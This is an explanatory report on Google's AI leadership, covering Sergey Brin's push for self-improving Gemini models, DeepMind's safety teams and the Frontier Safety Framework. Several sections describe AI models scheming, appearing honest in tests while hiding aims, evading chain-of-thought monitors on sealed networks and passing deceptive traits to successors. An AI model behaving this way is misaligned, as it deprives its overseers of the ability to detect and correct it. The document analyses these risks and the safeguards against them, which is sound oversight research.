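Neither Page nor Brin is known to have had a part in the 2025 change or the 2026 contract. Hassabis and Manyika signed the announcement, and the employees addressed their letter to Pichai. Turner spent months working out who could stop the deal and approached Dean, Hassabis, Pichai and the head of Google Cloud, but not Page or Brin. The founders may still have been involved, since a private word from either of them to Pichai could easily have gone unnoticed. They presumably voted against Proposal 11 in 2026, but it would have failed even without their votes.

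### Why a weapons pledge says little about successionism

The people who quit over the contract were mostly worried about what humans would do to other humans. Liguori didn't want to help kill people or make it easier to "escalate the brutality of war", according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She didn't leave out of fear that AI would turn against humanity. A successionist has no obvious stake in that dispute. Google's stated reason doesn't fit successionism well either, because someone who expects digital minds to inherit the world, and is content with that, has little cause to care whether democracies or dictatorships build them.

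Page reportedly feared a military takeover of AI, which would, if anything, have counted against the contract. He also reportedly wanted digital minds to be free, whereas an army that asks for "minimal refusal rates" wants them to obey. Many people who have never thought about digital minds are relaxed about weapons because they want their country to be well armed, though someone who thought human extinction was acceptable might be relaxed about weapons too.

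If successionism had guided the rewriting of the principles, Google would more likely have dropped its commitment to human control of AI than its weapons pledge. In the 2018 principles, Google promised that its AI would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control", and the current principles still call for human oversight. In the post that dropped the weapons ban, Google also announced an update to its Frontier Safety Framework that addressed the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control.

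Turner does see one connection between the contract and the risk of losing control of AI. Developers look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Google can't read that reasoning on a sealed military network, and the military may not have people trained to do it. A model that was scheming against its users would then be weakly supervised and close to powerful people and systems. This is a serious objection to how Google is supplying Gemini, and Google and the government could partly address it by training military staff to do the monitoring. But the danger comes from the network's secrecy, so it would apply to any company whose model runs there without that monitoring, whatever its founder thinks of digital minds.

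## What has Brin pushed for since he came back to work on Gemini?

Sergey Brin has tried hard to change how Google builds Gemini. He has told Gemini staff to work longer hours, let Google's own AI write more of their code, and concentrate on AI that helps build better AI. He has done this without an executive post. He has no known part in Google's recent military contracts.

### Why he came back

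When Brin stepped down as president of Alphabet in December 2019, he planned to study physics in cafés, but the pandemic soon closed them. He later said he had felt himself "spiraling", so he went back when Google let small numbers of staff into its offices. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying that the work gave him a "technical creative outlet". In 2024 Brin gave another reason, that the trajectory of AI was "so exciting", according to Ma (2025) in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*.

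Ma also credits the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 with drawing Brin back. Both explanations could be true, since Brin may already have been bored when ChatGPT gave him something urgent to do.

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's chatbots. In a talk at Stanford in December 2025, Brin said the company had then invested too little in computing power and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025)). He called OpenAI's decision to go ahead a "super smart insight".

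Brin believes Google lost its lead because it was too cautious, though he meant a fear of embarrassment, not of catastrophe. He drew the opposite lesson from Google Glass, the computerised spectacles he had promoted a decade earlier. He told the students that he had "jumped the gun" on Glass, and warned them that outside expectations and rising costs can force a company to release a product before it is ready. With Gemini, he has mostly acted on the belief that Google was too cautious.

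### The memo of February 2025

In late February 2025, Brin sent the Gemini staff a memo, which The Verge printed in full in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. He wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google had everything it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts.

Brin's first point was that "code matters most". He expected AGI to arrive with "takeoff, when the AI improves itself", probably with a lot of human help at first. Takeoff is a period in which AI advances speed up further advances, making progress very fast. He therefore wanted Google's engineers to become the most efficient in the world by using the company's own AI, which would have to work well on Google's code.

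Brin uses "AGI" in an unusual way. At a public event in June 2026, he defined it as AI that can improve itself, according to the summary published with *Where Frontier AI Is Headed* (2026), a transcript on CEOInterviews.AI. So by a race to AGI, he seems to mean a race to self-improving AI. He had told staff about that race more than a year before Reuters reported that he was steering resources towards self-improving AI.

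The memo's best-known line was that 60 hours a week is "the sweet spot of productivity". Brin warned that people who worked much longer could burn out, but he was harsher about those who did "the bare minimum", whom he called demoralising to everyone else. He also recommended coming to the office at least every weekday, though the memo did not change Google's official minimum of three days a week.

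A year and a half later, a DeepMind engineer told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and that people burn out when every week is a crunch. The engineer blamed the feeling of having to catch up, so Brin's memo may have contributed little.

A less striking point in Brin's memo had more to do with DeepMind's independence. He wanted to "minimize reporting lines across countries, cities, and buildings", which was awkward for a London lab whose owner was in California. Later in 2025, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, moved from London to Google's headquarters to take a second post as its chief AI architect. Nobody has shown that the memo led to the move, but it was the kind of change Brin was asking for.

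The rest was ordinary engineering advice, such as preferring simple solutions, making internal tools faster, and testing many ideas at small scale before spending heavily on one. Brin did not mention safety in the memo. This omission is more notable than it would be in most notes about productivity, because he was predicting that AI would start to improve itself and discussed this only as a reason to write better code.

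### What he meant by "nanny products"

Brin's last complaint was that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds". A punt is a reply that avoids the question, such as a chatbot declining to discuss an election. He wrote that Google could not "keep building nanny products" and needed to trust its users. The Verge interpreted this as a push to remove Gemini's guardrails.

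Gemini's image generator had already embarrassed Google in 2024 by producing pictures of racially diverse Nazis, apparently because the company had been overly careful to make its images inclusive. Brin did not say whether he had this episode in mind, but it fits his complaint.

"Trust our users" is a sensible argument against a filter that stops Gemini from giving political opinions, but a terrible one against a filter that stops it from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, because Google shouldn't trust the few users who would misuse those instructions. Brin's wording did not exempt the second kind of filter, and a manager under pressure to reduce refusals could weaken both. There is no public evidence that this happened.

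The complaint has even less to do with AI escaping human control. Filters limit what a user can get out of a model, but they don't stop a capable model from deceiving its developers or copying itself to another computer. In a "nanny" product, the AI overrules the user, so Brin was asking for AI that defers to people more.

### The push for self-improving AI

Gemini 3 briefly put Google ahead of its competitors in November 2025. In April 2026, as Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, Brin told hundreds of DeepMind staff at a town hall to move faster, Cai reported for Reuters. In a memo to DeepMind employees, he wrote that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents" for complicated tasks, according to The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic*. Agents are AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. A year earlier, he had only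 urged staff to use Google's AI.

DeepMind also formed a special team to improve its coding models. Brin and Kavukcuoglu were directly involved, according to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*. The team focused more on models trained on Google's private code, which would be more useful to the engineers building the next Gemini.

The need for such a team suggests that Brin's influence had limits. He had put coding first in a February 2025 memo, but an engineer told Nolan that Google did not prioritize it that summer because the company was preoccupied with protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat.

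The report that Brin steered resources towards recursive self-improvement comes from one anonymous source, and Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his involvement. Brin said in June that people exaggerated how much his presence had helped Gemini. But according to the summary of the same event, he described himself as a "rabble rouser" who pushed Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini team, and he has since talked openly about self-improvement. His push is therefore well established, but it is unclear how many chips or people it moved.

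### Why self-improvement makes control harder

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems with little or no human help. Google still needs people to do this work. Its models now help researchers design new models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find bugs, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Each task that AI takes over can speed up work on the next model, which may then take over more tasks.

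The speed is a danger in itself because it leaves safety researchers less time to study each model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first generation of AI takes twelve months to build and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Researchers would have six months to study the first model before its successor arrived, but less than three days to study the seventh, which would be far more capable.

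Progress may not speed up like that, because new models need chips, and large experiments take time however clever the researcher is. But Brin told the Stanford audience that better algorithms had contributed more to AI over the past decade than extra computing power had. If that is right, AI that is good at inventing algorithms could speed up progress considerably even without many new data centres.

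People could also lose track of what they are approving. When agents write most of the code, human reviewers have more to check and understand less of how it was written. A flawed model could also pass its flaws on to its successor. If it has learned to appear honest in tests without being honest, and it then writes the successor's training data or tests, the successor may learn to do the same and face weaker tests.

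Some work on self-improvement would make even careful testing less reliable, because a model that keeps learning after its release may no longer behave like the one the safety team examined. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis told Axios that Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild" after training (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026).

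The same tools could also help safety researchers write code and run experiments. Whether control gets harder overall depends partly on whether a company automates its safety work as quickly as its other work, and on whether it will wait when the tests fall behind.

At Stanford, Brin played down "doom and gloom forecasts" and said that today's AIs are "periodically dumb enough" that people always supervise them. That fairly describes many current systems, but it is poor reassurance from someone working on self-improving AI, because if he succeeds, the mistakes that lead people to supervise these systems will become rarer.

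### The change of 5 August 2026

By August, Google had delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because it still lagged in areas such as coding. On 5 August, Sundar Pichai announced the reshuffle in which Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind and Hassabis became its chair. Google did not attribute the reshuffle to the delays, but Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work", according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

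In a memo quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai, in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, that Hassabis would study AGI's effects on society and have few direct reports. Kavukcuoglu had the final say on the lab's major decisions, rather than Hassabis, the founder who had once wanted outsiders to oversee AGI.

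The change may have been smaller than it looked. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that it didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Five of Cai's sources also said Kavukcuoglu had overseen the development of Google's models for more than a year.

One of them said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. That is the closest there is to evidence that a founder helped choose the head of Google's AI lab, but Pichai had good reasons of his own for choosing him. Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years, was more closely involved in recent models than Hassabis, and got on well with Google Cloud, which sells AI to businesses.

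Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had jointly led Gemini's technical work, left the same day to start a company called Discovery Loop with two other prominent Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. Discovery Loop also plans to work on self-improving AI, using its automated research system first on its own AI designs, with money and computing power from Google, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

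Some staff under the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to Gemini. Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to their projects.

### Gemini 4

Google then sped up, releasing four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. In a round-table discussion about Argon, the first of them, Brin said that researchers and models were now working together on the next version, and that Google would already be several models further on by the time people saw the video. 凤凰网科技's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, adds that Vihan Jain is in charge of recursive self-improvement for Gemini at Google. He joked that you know the work has sped up when colleagues stop asking for chips and start asking for time on Argon.

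According to Google's safety report on Argon, agents were writing most of the company's production code and fixing bugs, but a person still had to review each change before it went in. That review is an effective safeguard as long as the reviewers have the time and skill to find problems.

Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in November that self-improvement was a major reason for the rapid releases. He also said Google would not completely give up human supervision, because AI far more capable than people might get out of control (观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026)). A successionist would hardly say that, and Kavukcuoglu is the executive Brin reportedly backed. The commitment is modest, though, since Google could keep it while giving up most of its supervision.

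### Did belief or competition drive Brin?

Brin wrote the memos, spoke at the town hall, joined the coding effort and reportedly used his standing to move resources. The evidence of a founder's involvement is stronger here than in any other episode since 2019.

Brin was hurrying Google towards AI that needs people less, which also partly fits successionism. But the reported view about digital minds is Page's, and Brin is not known to share it.

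The reasons Brin gave were competitive. He wrote of a race, a gap to close and rivals who were ahead. Asked at the June event what would come after AGI, he compared AI to the web and mobile phones and said that anyone who could answer would have "a fantastic company". Someone who hoped digital minds would inherit the world could have given a grander answer. Brin could be hiding such a hope, but his behaviour gives no reason to suspect it.

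A company seeking profit would make the same push. Google was losing customers' attention and leading researchers to Anthropic and OpenAI, and better coding models would give it a product to sell and help it catch up. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, described the industry's trillion-dollar spending on AI as a bet on self-improvement and admitted that current revenue could not justify it, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. If investors are paying for self-improving AI, an executive with no opinion about digital successors would still try to build it.

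Google's competitors are also pursuing recursive self-improvement. OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that AI may be about to enter that phase. For an October 2026 report, the company Gladstone AI interviewed researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and most expected the phase to begin within three to twelve months. Because all the leading companies are pursuing the same goal, Google's pursuit of it barely raises the odds that successionism played a part.

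Brin's role shows how much a founder can do without an executive job. As a director with no formal responsibility for Gemini, he helped hurry Google towards the kind of AI that may be hardest to control, though the company might have made the same push without him, perhaps some months later. He could have tried to use the same influence to slow that work down until safety testing caught up, but there is no public sign that he did.

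### What Page has been doing

Page has been much less visible. After stepping down in 2019, he kept funding Kitty Hawk, a flying-car company that closed in 2022. The Information reported in 2025 that he was building another company, Dynatomics, to design products with AI and have factories make them. Neither venture is evidence of whether he wants digital minds to replace people.

A few signs suggest that Page has stayed involved in Google's AI work. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Pichai had brought in both founders to discuss how to respond to ChatGPT. Three years later, when an interviewer asked Hassabis about Brin's return, Hassabis volunteered that Page was engaged too, "more strategically", while Brin was programming (transcript in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026)).

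In *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, Lichtenberg (2026) turned this into a claim that both men were "actively driving" Google's resurgence, which is more than Hassabis said about Page. Being engaged strategically could mean anything from setting Google's direction to giving Hassabis informal advice, and Hassabis offered no example. Cai's Reuters reports on the push for self-improvement and the August reshuffle describe Brin's part but don't mention Page having one.

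Speaking recently to the Stanford audience, Brin affectionately described Page as still so ambitious that he would find almost any plan too small and want "not just the solar system, the galaxy". This fits Tegmark's account of Page as wanting life to spread through space, but Brin was describing Page's ambition for big projects and did not mention digital minds.

Page may also have helped Brin by not objecting. Brin holds only about a quarter of Alphabet's votes, so his influence over executives depends partly on the assumption that Page would side with him. If Page disliked the rush towards self-improving AI, he could tell Brin or Pichai and expect them to listen. He may have done so privately, or he may agree with the rush. His reported optimism about digital minds would make agreement easy, as would wanting the company he founded to beat Anthropic.

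## Who works on AI safety at Google, and how much say do they have?

Sergey Brin's push for self-improving AI makes Google's safety staff more important. Google has several safety teams, but only one mainly studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. That team has grown, and Google has built some of that team's research into Gemini. There is no public sign that it or any other safety team can veto a launch.

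### Different jobs under one name

Control researchers try to ensure that AI systems much more capable than today's will do what people want and won't deceive them. Most of those at Google are on the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Rohin Shah leads. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say the team aims to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

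Misuse testers check whether a model would help someone do harm now, for example by explaining how to make a nerve agent. Until September 2026, a DeepMind team of about 90 people tested Google's models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. It also studied how chatbots affect their users psychologically, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

Ethics reviewers judge whether a project is fair and consistent with Google's published principles. They are more likely to ask whether a face-recognition product works equally well on everyone than whether an AI could escape.

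The jobs overlap, since Shah's team also tests whether models can act stealthily. But a company can do one job well and another badly, and headlines about "the safety team" can be misleading. For example, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) is about the 90-person team that tests for misuse, not Shah's.

### Who can stop a launch?

| Group | Main work | Where it sits | Power to stop a launch |
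|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety and Alignment Team | Keeping advanced AI under human control | Google DeepMind | None known, but helps assess severe risks |
| Gemini Safety | Safety training for current models | Google DeepMind (as of 2024) | None known, but changes the model itself |
| AI responsibility team (about 90 people) | Testing for weapons risks; studying chatbot users | Global affairs, from September 2026 | None known |
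| Project reviewers | Checking projects against the AI Principles | Mostly global affairs (as of 2024) | Unclear |

A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has to persuade Koray Kavukcuoglu or his boss, Sundar Pichai, probably through several layers of managers. Persuasion can work, as when Google left the Pentagon's drone contest after an internal ethics review, though that project was plainly about weapons. There is no known case of a safety team stopping a Gemini model. Google did delay its flagship model in 2026, but it did so because the model was weak at coding.

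Shah's team has had more visible success in adding safeguards. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team helped put probes into Gemini's production systems. A probe is a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of trouble, such as a request for help with a weapon. Adding probes was complicated because they affect many parts of Google's infrastructure. Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules on severe risks, with getting the company to start early.

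The team has also worked with Google's security staff to monitor the AI agents that Google uses internally. Some of its research examines how useful a model's written reasoning is for this monitoring. That reasoning often doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, but this happens mostly on tasks easy enough to do without writing anything down. On a hard task, such as sabotaging a project without getting caught, the model needs the written steps, so a monitor that reads them has a chance of detecting the sabotage. The team is preparing for future models that may reason without readable text.

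This is real influence, but not a veto. Gemini's engineers can accept a new safeguard with some extra work, whereas Google would lose customers if it refused to launch a model.

Shah seems fairly comfortable relying on influence. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in what companies do technically to make AI safe. He has an interest in believing this, though he is also well placed to know. He was unenthusiastic about companies making firm safety commitments in response to public or political pressure. But such commitments would be most useful when a safety team had failed to persuade its bosses.

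### How the teams developed

In a 2011 interview, before Google bought DeepMind, the lab's co-founder Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind has had a team working on AGI safety since 2016, and in early 2025 Legg was still its executive sponsor, the senior manager who backs it. Larry Page was running Alphabet when the team started and had the authority to prevent it, but he is not known to have asked for it or objected to it.

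DeepMind kept this technical work apart from Ethics & Society, a unit it had opened in 2017 that employed ethicists and policy researchers. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world* describes safety teams working on "specification, robustness, and assurance", which means telling an AI system what people want, making sure it still behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations, and checking and correcting it while it runs.

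Google had its own Ethical AI team in California, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was best known for showing that face-recognition software identified white people more accurately than Black people. In 2020 she co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT and Gemini. Google executives told her to retract it or take the Google authors' names off. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant research.

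Gebru replied with conditions for staying at Google. Her managers treated them as an ultimatum and told her they accepted her resignation. She said she had never offered to resign and that Google had fired her by email. The two sides agree on most of what happened but differ over what to call it. Google chose to end her employment immediately, so "fired" seems more accurate. Dean later apologised to staff for how Google had handled her exit. Google also decided that Megan Kacholia, the manager who had dismissed her, would no longer oversee the ethics researchers, Fortune (2021) reported.

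Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. She had been using a program to search her work emails for evidence that Gebru had suffered discrimination. Google said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing, which she could have done while also breaking the rules.

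Geoffrey Hinton left on better terms in May 2023. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had worked at Google for a decade. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and added that the company had "acted very responsibly". He was a respected voice but had no formal job in safety, so his departure did not remove a safeguard. In 2025 he criticised Google for dropping its weapons pledge.

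The Responsible Innovation team, which checked Google's projects against its AI Principles, had about 30 people. Its founder, Jen Gennai, suddenly left her post as leader in January 2024, and Google split the team up. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* quotes a spokesman saying that 90% of the staff had moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and 10% would stay where they were. Nobody seems to have lost their job.

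The team had carried out more than 500 reviews the year before, according to BTW Media, or about 17 per member, one every three weeks. Some projects probably needed only a quick look, but with that workload the team could not have examined many of them deeply. Google told reporters that the reviews would continue in a stronger form. That may have happened, but staff in a department that also handles spam and fraud have more reasons to postpone a review.

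DeepMind's control research was growing at the same time. In 2024 Anca Dragan, a computer scientist from the University of California, Berkeley, led the lab's AI Safety and Alignment organisation. It included Shah's team, the Gemini Safety team, and a group working on AI that respects people with different values.

### How many people work on control?

In August 2024, Shah's team said it had 30 to 50 people, depending on whom it counted. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. That month, TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of the lab's staff, had signed the letter against military contracts. This implies a total staff of about 4,000, of whom Shah's team made up roughly 1%.

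Shah and Farquhar give no newer headcount in their 2026 summary. The team was still recruiting that July, though Wiblin says in his introduction to the interview with Shah that DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Neither of those companies publishes a figure that uses the same definition. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees, according to the New York Times, so those 16 were also about 1% of its staff. But the count is a former employee's estimate, and he may have defined safety work differently from Shah.

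In early 2025, Shah thought Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team than DeepMind. If he was right, the share of staff working on control must have been several times higher at Anthropic, because it was a much smaller company.

These counts can understate or overstate the work on safety. Shah's lower and upper figures for one team differ by 20 people, and neither includes everyone who works on the safety of current models. Since 2024, work on severe risks has also spread to many other teams at Google, so his team's size now understates the effort. But a company can also make its safety team look large by relabeling ordinary product work as safety. More people don't always produce more research, either; by Shah's rough count, DeepMind and Anthropic published similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024.

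In February 2025, Shah wrote that none of his team's projects were held up by a lack of chips and that he didn't expect this to change. He thought adding a given percentage of staff would help about ten times as much as adding the same percentage of computing power. He was recruiting, so he had a reason to be upbeat, and Google's chips have since become a source of conflict between DeepMind and Google Cloud. But at least until then, the main limit on control research was how many people Google hired.

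### The move to global affairs

On 6 August 2026, the day after the change of leadership at DeepMind, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would move into corporate Google, Cai reported. The 90-person AI responsibility team was to leave DeepMind in early September for global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to an internal email seen by the Wall Street Journal later in August. That team's testing of models for biological weapons risks is technical work, so either its move was a separate decision or DeepMind's leaders were using "nontechnical" loosely.

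Some of the team feared that they would lose their independence and see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. They might then no longer know which questions to ask. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that some of them wanted to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down.

Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". It had made nearly the opposite argument in April 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google may have learned something since then, but it has not publicly explained why being close to the models now matters less.

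The new arrangement could make the testers more independent, because people in global affairs don't work for Kavukcuoglu. Auditors shouldn't rely for promotions on the managers whose work they audit. But the testers now share a division with lobbyists, who would find it awkward to tell legislators that Gemini is safe if colleagues had just found that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

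Their access to the models probably matters more than who their boss is. If the testers still get each model early and can send their findings straight to Kavukcuoglu, the move may do little harm. If they get it late or have to go through the policy staff, their tests could become a formality.

Shah's team appears to have stayed in DeepMind, since accounts of the move mention only the responsibility team. It therefore answers ultimately to Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for getting Gemini out quickly, and through him to Pichai.

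### Would an indifferent company pay for this?

Neither Page nor Brin is known to have taken part in the dismissals, the break-up of the Responsible Innovation team or the move to global affairs. They had left their executive roles a year before Google forced Gebru out.

Those decisions also affected people whose work a successionist would have no special reason to oppose. Gebru and Mitchell worried mainly about bias and other harms that AI was already causing, and Gebru has since argued that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts from such harms. The responsibility team studied weapons risks and the effects of chatbots on their users. A successionist would have more reason to close Shah's team, but Google has funded that kind of research for ten years.

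A company might fund safety research without caring whether humanity survives, because an agent that deceives its user or deletes the wrong files is a bad product. A safety team can also reassure regulators and attract researchers who might otherwise join Anthropic. Google's team was about 1% of DeepMind's staff, so it cost little relative to how much it helped the company's reputation.

Shah argues that reputation can't explain how the safety work began. When Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, an open interest in AGI safety was more likely to harm a researcher's career than help it. This is good evidence that the founders were sincere, but weaker evidence of why Google has kept funding the work since the subject became respectable.

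The kind of research the team did is better evidence of Google's motives. For years the team avoided the problems that Gemini's developers most wanted solved, because those problems seemed to reveal little about the dangers of future AI. It worked instead on methods Google had little commercial need for, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a claim too hard to check directly.

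The team has recently started working closely with Gemini's developers. One reason is that Gemini models may soon do AI research, as Brin hopes, and Shah and Farquhar want the models to be trustworthy before then. The change probably makes the team more useful, but it also makes it more plausible that Google funds the team for profit.

Google has long supported research with no obvious commercial use, which suggests that someone with influence over the budget cared about keeping AI under control. That person was more likely Legg or Hassabis than Page. Page could think it fine for AI to replace people and still leave a small team in London alone. The team's existence is therefore decent evidence that Google as a company isn't indifferent to human survival, but only weak evidence of Page's own views.

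OpenAI has treated its control researchers worse than Google has, although its leaders are not known for views like Page's. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team for controlling superhuman AI, then disbanded the team within a year. In February 2026 it broke up another group, set up to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The members got other jobs, and their former leader became "chief futurist" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, probably does more on control than Google. Google therefore seems to fall between the two companies, whereas one would expect it to do less than both if Page's reported view had shaped its spending on control.

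## Does Google test its models and publish the results as it promised?

No safety team at Google is known to have a veto over launches, so much depends on the company's own rules. The most important are in the Frontier Safety Framework, which covers how Google tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it must do if a model is dangerous. Google has also promised governments that it would publish safety information about its models. It did so late for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but has done much better since.

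### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), 3.1, on 17 April. For most of the dangers it covers, Google has set a critical capability level, the point at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. For two of the dangers, it has set a lower "tracked" level, where the harm would be significant but not severe.

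| Danger | Critical level | Tracked level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Creates a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | 2+ |
| Hacking | Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | 2+ |
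| Manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale | None | 2+ |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | None | 3 |
| AI that automates AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | None | 4 |
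| AI that evades human control | None of its own | Is stealthy and aware enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | No fixed level |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. They describe protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Google added level 2+, which has extra protection against dishonest insiders and well-funded hackers who don't work for a state.

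Google tests how close a new frontier model comes to these levels before first releasing it outside the company, though it may skip this for a small release to trusted testers. A model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests, so Google also sets alert thresholds a little lower. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google has to examine the danger more closely and decide how to respond.

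If a model reaches a critical level, Google must add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that this risk is acceptable. It may release the model widely only after "the appropriate governance function" approves. For the dangers in the last three rows of the table, Google must also get this approval before risky internal uses, such as letting the model automate AI research, because a model that can evade its overseers is dangerous even before release.

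But a model that might significantly undermine human control reaches only a tracked level, so Google has to assess the danger periodically but doesn't have to write a safety case. Google regards this as the point where such risks "may begin to arise" and expects them to become severe once AI can greatly speed up AI research. That expectation could be mistaken, because a model might be very good at hiding its aims without being a very good researcher.

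### The hacking threshold as an example

Gemini 3 Pro crossed Google's alert threshold for hacking in 2025, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the newer model did too. In a passage that ConductAtlas quotes, Google said the newer model was better at hacking but still didn't give attackers enough help to reach the critical level. Google therefore had to study the danger and keep its safeguards in place, but it did not need a safety case.

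If a later Gemini did reach the critical level, Google might train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and block the tricks users find for getting around refusals. Testers would then try to defeat those safeguards. Google would use the results to judge how much releasing the model would raise the chance of a serious attack, and would present its case to whoever has to approve the release.

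Google may consider what is already on the market when it makes that judgement. If a rival's public model is just as capable at hacking and has weaker safeguards, attackers gain little from Gemini, so Google can accept a release that it might otherwise reject. This makes sense for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google makes no such allowance when it decides whether its safeguards against loss of control are good enough.

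### Who decides?

Google doesn't identify "the appropriate governance function". It has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which works closely with an AGI Safety Council led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The framework names neither council. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the framework's governance section "thin". The section is a single paragraph about reviews and "escalation procedures".

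The thresholds also leave much to judgement. Google doesn't put a number on "severe scale", and it acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". So a manager who wanted to release a model could probably find a defensible reading of the rules that allowed it.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge of it. An external review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), found "substantive new concerns" that affected how much the argument covered. It also warned that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. Google deserves credit for publishing something that outsiders could criticise, but the framework doesn't require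 it to show safety cases to anyone outside the company.

### What has changed since 2024

Google has revised the framework three times. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI rules, describes the first version.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Added deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' aims |
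| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Added manipulation, sharpened the critical levels and explained risk assessment in more detail |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Added tracked levels, tighter security and a governance section; made rules on loss of control a regular part of the framework |

Google's rules on human control have become more detailed, including in the version it announced on the day it dropped its weapons pledge, but its commitment to pausing has weakened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger line. Under version 3.1, Google can continue training a model that has reached a critical level before its safeguards for release are ready, if it considers the weights secure enough.

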